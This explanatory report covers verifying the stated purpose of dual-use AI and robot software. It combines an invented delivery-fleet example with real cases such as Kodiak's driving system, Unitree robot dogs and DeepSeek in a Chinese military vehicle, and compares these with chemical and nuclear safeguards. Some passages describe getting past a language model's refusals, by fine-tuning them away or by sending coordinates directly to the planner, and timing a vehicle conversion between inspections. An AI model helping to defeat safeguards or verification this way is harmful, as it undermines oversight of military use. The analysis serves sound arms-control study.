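# Verifying the Intended Purpose of Dual-Use AI Software

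## What it means to verify a purpose

Dual-use software has both civilian and military uses. A program that steers a robot around obstacles works in a warehouse and on a battlefield, and the same is true of programs that recognise objects in a camera image or turn speech into commands. Officials who license exports, companies that buy robots and states that sign treaties sometimes need to know what a particular system is for. They start with a declaration from the firm that made it, the declaring party. The declaration states the system's intended purpose, meaning how the firm intends it to be used, under what conditions and by whom. Someone else, the verifier, has to find out whether the declaration is true.

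Reading software seldom establishes its intended purpose. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives three reasons why inspecting AI in military systems is hard: the code is long, and the parts produced by machine learning can be unintelligible even to skilled engineers; an AI program runs without any visible sign; and states and companies guard their algorithms from competitors. Even an inspector who understood every line would learn what the software can do, but not necessarily what it is for, because a freight company and an army may want it to do the same thing.

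### Where a purpose lies

Export law defines dual-use items by what they can be used for, regardless of anyone's intention. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, they are items, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, describe a broader sense, common in debates about technology and society, in which a technology has a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. The export-control sense is more useful to a verifier because it does not treat military uses, such as an army ambulance, as harmful by definition.

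Lawyers who specialise in armed conflict use "dual-use" for objects, such as power stations, that serve civilians and soldiers at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models making military decisions, quotes the treaty rule behind this usage, under which an object can be a military objective because of its "nature, location, purpose or use". The rule lists an object's nature separately from its purpose, which is what someone intends to do with it. It also separates nature from use, so a lorry requisitioned by an army has a new use but the same nature.

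*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) illustrates the problem with a scenario in which a user asks an AI system for help increasing the range and payload of a home-built drone. The user explains that the drone will carry medical supplies to remote villages after disasters. The design file would be identical if the cargo were harmful, and the engineering is in university textbooks. Only the user's own statement marks the project as humanitarian, and the AI system cannot check it.

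So a system's purpose depends on the system itself, what its maker declares about it, and what its user does with it. The use can change long after the maker has finished. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, describes dual-use as a movement of capabilities between settings, and gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance. Such a move can happen without any change to the code. It can also happen without the maker's consent. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now build attack drones on Betaflight, an openly published flight-control program.

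### A fleet of 400 vehicles

In an invented example, a firm exports 400 driverless delivery vehicles for use in ports and warehouses. Workers give each vehicle about 50 spoken instructions a day, which a language model turns into driving tasks. Under the firm's published rules, the vehicles refuse to locate, follow or strike people. The firm also sells the same driving software to an army.

The whole fleet handles 20,000 instructions a day, or 7.3 million in a year of continuous work, so nobody will read them all.

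Each vehicle contains two kinds of software. The autonomy stack, which the army also buys, lets the vehicle sense its surroundings, locate itself, plan a route and move. A language model on top of it interprets speech.

A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to input. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the weights "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model". Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. The kind of language model used in the vehicles is usually a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks.

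Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. The firm might fine-tune its language model on recordings of dockworkers so that it can process port slang correctly. Someone else with the weights could fine-tune it until it stopped refusing certain requests, and it would still look like the same product from the outside.

A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The firm's rule about not following people belongs in such a document. However, the model's weights, not the document, produce its behaviour. A developer trains the model in the hope that its behaviour will match the specification, and how closely it does should be measured.

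### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the firm tells a foreign port authority that "this system is for logistics and will refuse military tasks". That statement contains or presupposes three separate assurances, and each can be true while the others are false.

The purpose claim is that the system is for civilian work. The evidence for it lies mostly outside the machine, in who ordered the vehicles, who paid, where they went and what they carry once they arrive. Contracts, shipping records, company registers and site visits can help establish these facts. The software can also provide some evidence. SIPRI observes that developers label and curate training data with a goal in mind, so a data set often reflects their intentions more and more as it takes shape. Thousands of labelled images of armoured vehicles would be hard to explain in a warehouse robot's training data. But such evidence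 is more useful for showing that a system has a military purpose than for ruling one out, and it can't rule one out for the fleet because the army uses the same driving software.

The identity claim is that the software now running is the software that someone examined. Checking it means comparing the two, and the evidence is the most exact of the three claims. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, shows whether two copies match. Attestation, a signed report from a device's hardware, states which software the device is running. The claim has to hold for all 400 vehicles and after every update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, to the software around it or to the way people use it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

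The values claim is that the system's stated values limit what it does. If this is true, the system will refuse a worker who tells a vehicle to follow a particular man, even when someone rewords the request or splits it into innocent-looking steps. The evidence for this claim is the system's behaviour over many trials, and perhaps also what researchers can find inside the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a verifier may also want to know a model's training history and innate properties, which checks on a public product do not reveal.

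The values claim may also cover only part of the machine. Mittelsteadt stresses that a mechanical system is a set of subsystems, each often with its own algorithms. In the fleet, the language model can refuse a task, but the autonomy stack beneath it drives to whatever coordinates it receives. An owner could avoid any refusal by disconnecting the language model and sending coordinates straight to the planner, however well the model had done in tests.

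The identity and values claims can both be true while the purpose claim is false. An army depot could acquire twenty of the vehicles through a dealer and use them to carry artillery shells from a railhead to a store. Every file would match the examined version, and the language model would refuse any request to locate, follow or strike a person, but nobody at the depot would make one. Conversely, an honest port operator with no military connection may be running vehicles that would follow a man through the container yard if anyone asked. The depot case also shows a gap in the wording, since "logistics" can include military work and a rule against harming people does not forbid hauling ammunition.

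### Verification, audit, certification and testing

Arms controllers and computer scientists use "verification" to mean different things. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Mittelsteadt notes that computer scientists use the word for analysing whether software behaves as expected. The strictest form is formal verification, which DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a British government guide, describes as using mathematical methods to establish that a system satisfies some requirement.

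Verifying how software behaves is easy to confuse with verifying what it is used for. An engineer might prove that the fleet's braking software always stops a vehicle within a set distance, and report the software as verified. A diplomat could take that to mean the firm is keeping its word. But the proof holds equally for the army's copy, so it doesn't show whether the firm is.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for checking products and organisations, draws a further distinction. It reserves "verification" for confirming that a claim is true, and notes that the term suits claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained. It uses "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. By these definitions, strictly speaking, nobody can verify a purpose. One can verify where the vehicles went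 last year and validate what the owner says about next year. Most writers on AI and arms control ignore the distinction, but it is a sound guide to how much confidence to expect, since evidence can prove past conduct but can only make a claim about intentions more or less plausible.

The other terms are less ambiguous. ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, such as counting how many of 1,000 scripted requests to follow someone a vehicle refuses. An audit obtains information about a product, process or organisation and evaluates it objectively against stated requirements. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the requirements are met; if the maker issues the statement, it is only a declaration. All of these depend on a written requirement, so a certificate for braking distance gives no information about customers.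 ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

A favourable result can also do harm. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a state breaking an agreement may, in relatively rare cases, use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". A firm with something to hide may be tempted to do the same, and the easiest way is to invite a thorough check of a claim that doesn't cover what it is hiding.

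### Four verifiers and what they can see

How much a verifier can conclude depends heavily on access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites the auditing profession's rule that an auditor with less than a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, done mainly through the interface that customers use, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. In such an audit, the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. A months-long audit in which they also examine internal records and confirm that the audited model is the deployed one might cost $1 million or more. Even this more thorough audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors.

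The licensing officer, the government official who decides whether an export may go ahead, works from documents. According to EUR-Lex, an exporter applying for authorisation in the European Union must give complete information on the end user, the country of destination and the end use, and must keep records of its exports for five years. This information bears directly on the purpose claim but hardly on the other two, because an officer does not normally run the software, and SIPRI notes that transfers of software and models are mostly intangible and so much less visible to the authorities than physical goods crossing a border. If the firm shipped 400 vehicles under licence and sent new weights over the internet a year later, the officer might never learn about the new weights.

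A buyer such as the port authority can test the vehicles in its yard every day, write inspection rights into the contract and send an auditor to the supplier. It usually cannot see the weights, the training data or the supplier's other customers. The supplier may know little more than the buyer if the language model came from another developer. In that case, Brundage and colleagues' argument implies that an audit of the supplier is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The buyer wants assurance about the vehicles' purpose, but it also has to satisfy the licensing officer about its own.

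The safety regulator asks whether the vehicles will injure anyone. Its legal powers may let it demand documents, inspect premises and require tests before sale, which can give it the best technical access of the four. But because its remit is safety, a regulator that studies how the fleet detects pedestrians has no particular reason to ask who else uses the detector. Brundage and colleagues also find that AI systems currently get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains, so the regulator's advantage may be smaller in practice than in law.

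A rival state has the least access and the most reason for suspicion. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, recount how the United States and the Soviet Union first verified their nuclear agreements only by "national technical means", meaning satellites and other intelligence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections, with managed access to named bases, and the START I treaty of 1991 came with a 74-page inspection protocol. The last treaty between the two largest nuclear powers has since expired without a replacement. Inspection access is also usually reciprocal. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a state can expect to look into others' affairs only as far as it lets them look into its own.

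Satellites can detect missiles and could count the 400 vehicles in their ports, but they could not show which instructions the vehicles would refuse. The opponent may also have far more resources than a dishonest exporter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. Arms controllers accept less than certainty in these conditions. Mittelsteadt quotes the standard of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, which was to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side its benefit. A rival could have months to respond to a missile factory, but far less time if a state can convert a delivery fleet to military use with a software update. Brundage and colleagues use "treaty-grade" only for audits that would hold up against such an adversary, with hardware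 attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. In January 2026 they judged such audits not yet feasible, and possible by late 2027 only if substantial investment began soon.

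## Why logistics and military robots run the same software

The invented firm sells one driving program to ports and to an army, and real firms also sell the same software to civilian and military customers. Kodiak AI, a Californian company, makes a self-driving system called the Kodiak Driver, which drives trucks for an energy company in the Permian Basin, an American oil region. In February 2026 the US Marine Corps hired Kodiak to install the system in a vehicle that carries anti-ship missiles. Both customers can use it because most of the task of driving is the same whatever the vehicle carries.

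### The stack, layer by layer

Each program in an autonomy stack uses the output of the one before. The first stage is sensing, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data about the surroundings. Military versions can differ here, mostly in hardware, because an enemy can detect the energy that radar and lidar emit and because soldiers need to replace broken parts quickly. *Kodiak Launches its First Autonomous Military Prototype Vehicle* (2023), from Kodiak Robotics (since renamed), describes "DefensePods", which are adapted from the sensor housings on the company's freight trucks. The company says a technician without special training can swap one in the field in ten minutes or less.

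Localisation software works out where the vehicle is. A delivery vehicle can combine satellite positioning with a detailed map made in advance. An army can't count on either, because an enemy can jam the signals and nobody may have mapped the ground, but according to Kodiak AI it doesn't need separate software. The company's *From Commercial Success To Mission Focused*, an account of a three-day US Army exercise in Hawaii in 2026, reports that its system drove off-road with satellite and radio signals denied, and explains that the company had built the system to work without such maps. Freight operators also have reason to want this, since satellite signals fail in tunnels and roadworks make maps out of date.

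Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Kodiak fuses data from several kinds of sensor in one large model, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese financial news item about the company's latest safety assessment. Such a model has to find a person in the road whether the vehicle is carrying furniture or missiles. The classes, or types of object the model can identify, may differ, since a port needs "forklift" and "container" and an army may want "tank".

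Planning chooses a route and a path along it, and the same functions serve both markets. Roaten reports in *US marines to upgrade robotic launcher vehicle* that Oshkosh Defense, which makes the Marines' missile carrier, received a contract worth more than $29 million for work including better obstacle avoidance, automatic driving and navigation between waypoints. A port operator would want all three. Military and civilian planners are more likely to differ in their settings than in their functions. A delivery vehicle should stop for anyone who steps in front of it, but if a military vehicle followed that rule, an enemy could capture it by standing in the road.

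The control layer converts the planned path into steering, braking and acceleration. Its settings depend on the vehicle's weight, tyres and engine. Betaflight, which Ukrainian manufacturers use in attack drones, is control software for small multi-rotor aircraft. Many times a second, it compares how the aircraft is turning with how the pilot wants it to turn, and adjusts the motors to correct any difference. A racing drone and a drone carrying explosives both need this to stay in the air. Righetti and Boulanin consider open flight-control software riskier than an open design for a surgical robot, because people can misuse it more directly and a machine that moves around can do harm on a larger scale.

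In the top layer of the software, a language model may turn spoken or written orders into tasks. The civilian and military versions could differ most in behaviour here, since an army would want to fine-tune away some of the model's refusals, while sharing nearly everything else. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and the Chinese armed forces use Llama, Meta's openly available language model. In February 2025 Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, unveiled the P60, a military vehicle said to carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records that year, reported that the vehicle was powered by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download.

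The model's role in the P60 is unclear. It might interpret orders, plan missions or do something simpler. Neither company responded to Reuters. The agency also saw a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba. It could not establish whether all the products had been built. The US State Department accuses DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military. The P60 alone would not prove that, because Norinco could have downloaded a model without asking DeepSeek.

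### The Kodiak Driver, from freight to missiles

In December 2022 Kodiak Robotics announced a contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces. The contract was worth up to $50 million including options, and the Army wanted prototypes for its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme. A year later Kodiak unveiled a Ford F-150 pickup with adapted sensor pods, which soldiers could also drive remotely. Kodiak said that the pickup ran the same software as its long-haul trucks and that fitting the system to it took less than six months.

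Kodiak made these claims about a product it sells, so it had a reason to stress how easily the product moves between vehicles. "The same software" could mean identical files or shared code with different settings and separately trained models. The announcement contains no version number or hash that an outsider could use to tell which.

The military work also improved the freight product. Before the pickup was ready, Kodiak Robotics tested its system off-road in its own semi-trucks. The company says off-road testing led to tougher hardware and better handling of dust, rocks and other small obstacles on the highway. An inspector might therefore find features in a civilian truck that came from military work but serve a civilian purpose.

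Kodiak AI received about $30 million for the Army's combat vehicle programme, which the Army has since cancelled and redesigned. In February 2026 it won a contract for the Marines' ROGUE-Fires vehicle, in which it said it would use its existing software and hardware interfaces. Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026) reports that the vehicle carries a launcher with two anti-ship missiles, and that Forterra, another driverless-technology company, had won a contract to automate it a year earlier.

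The launcher was already running autonomy software from a logistics programme before either company became involved. In *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*, Aliotta (2021) traced the software to US Army projects in which a crewed vehicle leads a convoy of uncrewed ones, for tasks such as resupply. An exporter could truthfully have described the convoy software as "for logistics".

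On 24 March 2026 Kodiak, Epirus and General Dynamics Land Systems unveiled the Leonidas Autonomous Ground Vehicle, a commercial Ford F600 truck carrying a device that disables drones with high-power microwaves. Epirus makes the device, and General Dynamics Land Systems, a tank manufacturer, integrated the parts. General Dynamics Land Systems (2026) said that the truck can drive itself or take commands from a remote operator, and that it could defend military bases, airports and ports. An Epirus spokesperson told Roaten that integration took less than four months (*Epirus unveils new directed energy weapon AGV*).

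The truck was a prototype. Ray Moldovan, a General Dynamics manager, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *General Dynamics-led team unveils self-driving truck with microwave counter-drone tech* (2026) that it had not yet been tested against drones while driving itself. He also said the system could work with any commercial truck. If so, the choice of truck does not prevent conversion, although this conversion took three specialised companies and an existing weapon.

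Kodiak and General Dynamics have since agreed to develop more military vehicles together. They said the adapted Ford could also support resupply, surveillance and manoeuvre (ASDNews). General Dynamics exhibited the truck again at a US Army trade show in October 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA*). Elsewhere the market has begun to move beyond prototypes. Williams (2026), in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, reported a deal worth nearly $20 million for vehicles to support air defence.

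Kodiak's income is still mostly civilian. *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reports revenue of $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, including a one-time payment of $0.5 million for defence work. By then the company had delivered 37 driverless trucks to its oilfield customer, and it planned to start running five more for IKEA between Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. A verifier who saw only these accounts would have little reason to expect the company's software to run on a missile carrier.

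### Open code and copied designs

Unlike Kodiak, the developers of open software do not choose who uses their product. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a free collection of software that the programs in a robot use to exchange messages. Righetti and Boulanin note that it began as a civilian project and now supports the development of military robots through a version called ROS-M.

One argument is that openness in robotics makes weapons cheaper to build. Only a few well-resourced groups, such as states, can produce a nuclear weapon, but any motivated group can assemble a mobile robotic weapon from published designs and shop-bought parts. Islamic State has used commercial drones and open-source software to do this for almost a decade. Biology preprint servers screen papers for dangerous material before posting them, but robotics has no equivalent.

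Righetti and Boulanin nevertheless think that closing the field would be very damaging. Even experts find much published code hard to reuse unless someone has tested and documented it properly. They want researchers to weigh the likelihood of misuse against its severity and restrict only the riskiest material, for example by releasing it in stages or only to known users. Such measures could affect future work, but they come too late for ROS and Betaflight, which anyone can already copy. Export controls generally don't cover published software.

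Robot dogs went the other way, from military research to a consumer product. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) cites former participants in the research who say that Unitree, a Chinese company, based its most successful models on work funded by the US Army. From 2010 to 2020 the Army funded an alliance of universities, laboratories and companies, with General Dynamics Land Systems as its main commercial partner. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania replaced the heavy central gearbox with motors in the robot's legs. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built on this design to make a robot called Mini Cheetah.

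Ben Katz, who helped develop Mini Cheetah, told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. The Mini Cheetah researchers had published their results openly, and Martina writes that Unitree did nothing underhanded in using them. Unitree is said to have taken mechanical design rather than code, so comparing the software would not have revealed the connection.

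The robots then returned to military use. Chinese state television has shown a modified Unitree B1 firing a rifle, although the company says its products are for civilians and pledged in 2022 not to weaponise them. In September 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1. That month the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two Go2s because it could not find enough American robots of satisfactory quality. The Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

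A rifle on a robot dog does not show that the manufacturer helped put it there, since the Marines presumably armed theirs without Unitree. The timing of a robot's military use can be better evidence of the manufacturer's involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that Unitree unveiled its AS2-W robot weeks after an armed version appeared in military drills. If the two were the same model, soldiers had it before the public launch and probably got it from Unitree. Kharon, a research firm that investigated the company, concluded that its ties to China's defence sector appear to be far deeper than people had understood.

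Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. On 29 September 2026 the US Army announced five winners of a competition to assess what commercial humanoids could contribute to military operations (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). One winner, IHMC Robotics, entered a robot called Alex. The Army is exploring uses for machines that companies are already developing, so any military humanoid that follows may well share its software with a civilian one from the start.

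### Why companies don't write it twice

A driving system costs far more to develop than most military customers pay. Kodiak's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $50.4 million, by Wallace's figures, which is more than the Army paid over its entire three-year contract. The company could not have financed a second driving system from military orders of that size.

Driving data is just as hard to duplicate. Developers need many hours on the road to find the rare situations where their software fails. CFi.CN reported that Kodiak's oilfield trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work by the end of September 2026. The Army originally ordered two pickups, which would have had to drive day and night for more than three years to match that.

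The Pentagon's "commercial-first" procurement strategy also favours adapting commercial systems, because they cost less, arrive sooner and already have suppliers. General Dynamics and Kodiak cite the strategy as their reason for choosing a Ford, according to ASDNews. Moldovan told Roaten that the companies have more to offer the less they alter a proven commercial system. The Army's combat vehicle programme also bought software separately from hardware, so a software company could compete without building a vehicle. Other manufacturers have responded to the demand. Shephard's *AUSA 2026* (2026) describes several that showed uncrewed versions of existing military and commercial vehicles in October 2026.

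Robot foundation models could reduce the remaining work. Engineers moving a conventional stack to a new machine have to adapt perception to its sensors and control to its body. A general model trained on many kinds of robot has already learned some of this, so a user may only need to fine-tune it on examples from the new machine. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models of this type are becoming "misuse-ready" because they require less engineering effort. They do not measure the reduction, and neither do Kodiak's two conversion times (under six months in 2023 and under four in 2026), since the projects were different and both figures come from the companies.

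### Where a purpose leaves traces

The object classes that a model is trained to recognise are the most direct evidence of purpose inside the software. Reuters found two dozen Chinese tenders and patents in which the military sought to make drones recognise and track targets, and a model trained to do that needs examples of the targets. But a missile carrier that only has to drive can treat a tank as an obstacle like any other, so its software doesn't need a separate class for tanks. Some newer perception models have no fixed list of classes and can search for whatever a user describes in words. An inspector who found such a model in one of the 400 delivery vehicles would learn little from the absence of a "tank" label.

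Weapons need mounts, power and a way to receive commands. Moldovan told Roaten that General Dynamics powered the microwave device on the Leonidas truck by connecting the transmission to a purpose-built generator. Refrigerated lorries and crane trucks also draw extra power from their engines, so an inspector has to compare a truck's power supply with what its declared cargo needs.

The link between a vehicle and its operator can help show whether software is meant for military use. A remote connection alone is not enough, because driverless freight companies also need to contact their vehicles. In Hawaii, soldiers watched live video from Kodiak's vehicle on devices that were already part of the Army's system for tracking events on the battlefield. Kodiak AI says this "turns a logistics platform into a force multiplier". Software that sends data in an army's own format has few civilian uses,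 although an army's ordinary supply lorries might also carry it.

Operating rules are the settings that determine where a vehicle may go, how fast, and what it does when something goes wrong. For example, a port would normally want a vehicle to stop if it loses its radio link, while an army may want it to continue to its destination. A verifier can read these settings, but the owner can change them in minutes, so they are only evidence of how the vehicle was set up on the day of the inspection.

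### What a shared component proves

Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing officer thinks 5% of the delivery vehicles' buyers are secretly acting for an army. The officer then learns that the army's own vehicles run the same autonomy stack. This should not change the 5% estimate, because every delivery vehicle has that stack, whether its buyer is honest or not.

A trace that is much more common in military vehicles than in civilian ones is strong evidence of a military purchase. Suppose an unexplained high-power connector appears in 30% of vehicles bought for an army and 1% of the others. Finding one multiplies the odds that the vehicle was bought for an army by 30, from 1 to 19 to 30 to 19, which raises the probability from 5% to about 61%. Finding none lowers it only to about 3.6%, because most military vehicles don't have the connector either.

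A verifier can still learn from a shared stack what the vehicles could do. If the stack drives a missile carrier across rough ground, the delivery version can probably do the same, perhaps with different sensors and settings. The verifier can also get some idea of how long a conversion might take. If the makers of the Leonidas truck are right about their four-month figure, an owner who knew when yearly inspections would happen could convert a vehicle, use it and convert it back between them.

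The way people obtain a component affects what a verifier can infer about its maker. Anyone can download Betaflight or a DeepSeek model, so finding one in a weapon doesn't show whether its developers agreed to that use. The Kodiak Driver is a commercial product that Kodiak installs and supports. If it turned up in the vehicles of an army that Kodiak did not list as a customer, it would have to have got there through an undisclosed sale, a resale or a theft, and the verifier could start by checking the company's contracts.

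## Turning a stated purpose into claims that can be checked

Suppose an inspector finds one of the 400 delivery vehicles at an army camp, unloading tents. The firm has declared that its vehicles are "for civilian use". The firm could reply that tents are civilian goods, that the army borrowed the vehicle from a port, or that it never intended this use. All three replies are compatible with the declaration, which doesn't specify whose use counts, over what period, or which work is civilian.

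*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. It notes that AI developers' promises, such as not selling systems "intended to cause harm", are often too vague for outsiders to assess. A firm's statement that its software is "for civilian use" has the same defect, because no observation would prove it false. Lawmakers and treaty negotiators have dealt with this problem by tying purpose to things an outsider can see.

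### Purpose on paper: the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and sales materials and statements. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

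An official can therefore establish an intended purpose by reading the firm's documents, such as its manual and sales materials. The sales materials may be the most revealing, since a firm can describe only civilian uses in its manual while its salespeople look for other customers. If a slide at a defence fair showed the delivery vehicle towing a field gun, it would be evidence of a military purpose, whatever the manual stated.

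The definition covers only the provider's intention, so a port that lends its vehicles to an army does not change their intended purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a guard might tell a vehicle to follow a suspected thief through the container yard, and this is no less foreseeable if the manual forbids it.

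Providers also have a motive to declare a narrow purpose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some suppliers of general-purpose AI were trying to reduce their exposure to the Act by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. Such a declaration may reflect what a company wants to be responsible for more than how it expects customers to use its product.

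The Act excludes AI systems in so far as anyone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification, according to the text in *Article 2 Scope*, an annotated copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Recital 24, an explanatory passage, deals with mixed cases. If a provider markets a system for both military and civilian purposes, the provider must comply with the Act. An army's own use of that system is still excluded, as is its use of a system marketed only for civilian work. Anyone who uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, brings it under the Act and must make sure it complies.

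The twenty delivery vehicles at the army depot would therefore leave the Act's scope when they began hauling shells, even if the vehicles themselves had not changed. If the firm sold the military version of its driving software as a separate product for defence only, that version would probably be outside the Act's scope from the start, even if its files were identical to the civilian version's.

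Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, objects in Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Recital 24 does cover them in substance, but only to settle whether the Act applies. If a verifier proved that an army was driving the vehicles, this would show that the Act does not govern that use, not that anyone had broken it.

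*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions and the military exclusion unchanged. It extended the role of declared purpose. A component now has a "safety function" if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its declared purpose. The amendment also delayed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and left most regulation of AI in machinery to the separate machinery law.

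### Chemicals: types and quantities

A company writes its own documents, so it can easily adjust a purpose that exists only on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a physical test. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, which administers the treaty, explains the treaty's "general purpose criterion". Under this rule, a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. Article II of the treaty allows this exception only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

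Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists of chemicals, but the criterion covers it anyway. Industry uses it widely, and attackers have used it as a weapon. A waterworks that treats 10 million litres a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre would need 20 kilograms a day, or about 7.3 tonnes a year. If inspectors found 500 tonnes in its store, enough for 68 years, they would have reason to doubt the declared purpose even without direct evidence of intent.

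The treaty prohibits a particular use of chemicals instead of a type of user, so its drafters did not have to define "civilian". Its permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. An army may keep a toxic rocket fuel, for instance. The fleet's declaration could likewise name the tasks that the vehicles must not perform.

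### Nuclear material: amounts and deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Much of its work is looking for diversion, the removal of declared material for some other use. Inspectors can do this without knowing a government's intentions, by comparing its records with the material in storage.

Nuclear inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must notice it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the amount as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. An older IAEA glossary sets detection goals of one month for weapon-usable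 material that has not been irradiated in a reactor, three months for weapon-usable material that has, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or conversion. These goals apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material in the country.

The deadlines are based on an estimate of how quickly a cheating state could act. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the rule that detection time should roughly match the time needed to turn diverted material into weapon components. The estimate of that time assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested everything else.

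The values also reflect budget limits. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which the agency could hardly afford. He argues that a state might divert enough for a weapon while staying under the current threshold, and that the agency should keep reviewing this "hole".

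Counting declared material also doesn't show whether the declaration is complete. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states in 2024. For 61 others that had granted it the same extended access, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities.

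### What software lacks

Both treaties depend on measuring physical material. If plutonium leaves a store, a careful count reveals the loss. Copying the fleet's driving software leaves the original in place, so counting files at the port would not reveal that an army now had it too. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that people can reproduce AI code and models at negligible cost, whereas inspectors can count and track physical goods such as chips and robots.

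The quantity of software also doesn't show what it is for. The waterworks uses up chlorine at a predictable rate, but one copy of the driving software could serve a single port or a whole army. The type of software is no better as evidence, since the port and the army may run the same files. Conversion time, which the IAEA uses to set its deadlines, might be months for a vehicle that needs a weapon mount and minutes for one that needs only new settings.

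The vehicles, however, can be counted, as fuel rods can. Suppose a port's cargo records account for 30 trips a day by each vehicle, averaging 2 kilometres, or 60 kilometres a day. If the odometers show an average of 90 kilometres a day, a third of the driving has no declared purpose. A verifier could also set a significant quantity and a deadline for detecting its diversion. If 20 vehicles were enough to supply an artillery unit and fitting them out took four months, a monthly count would reveal their absence with about three months to spare. For a use that requires no fitting out, such as hauling shells, a monthly count would be too slow.

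### Writing the claims

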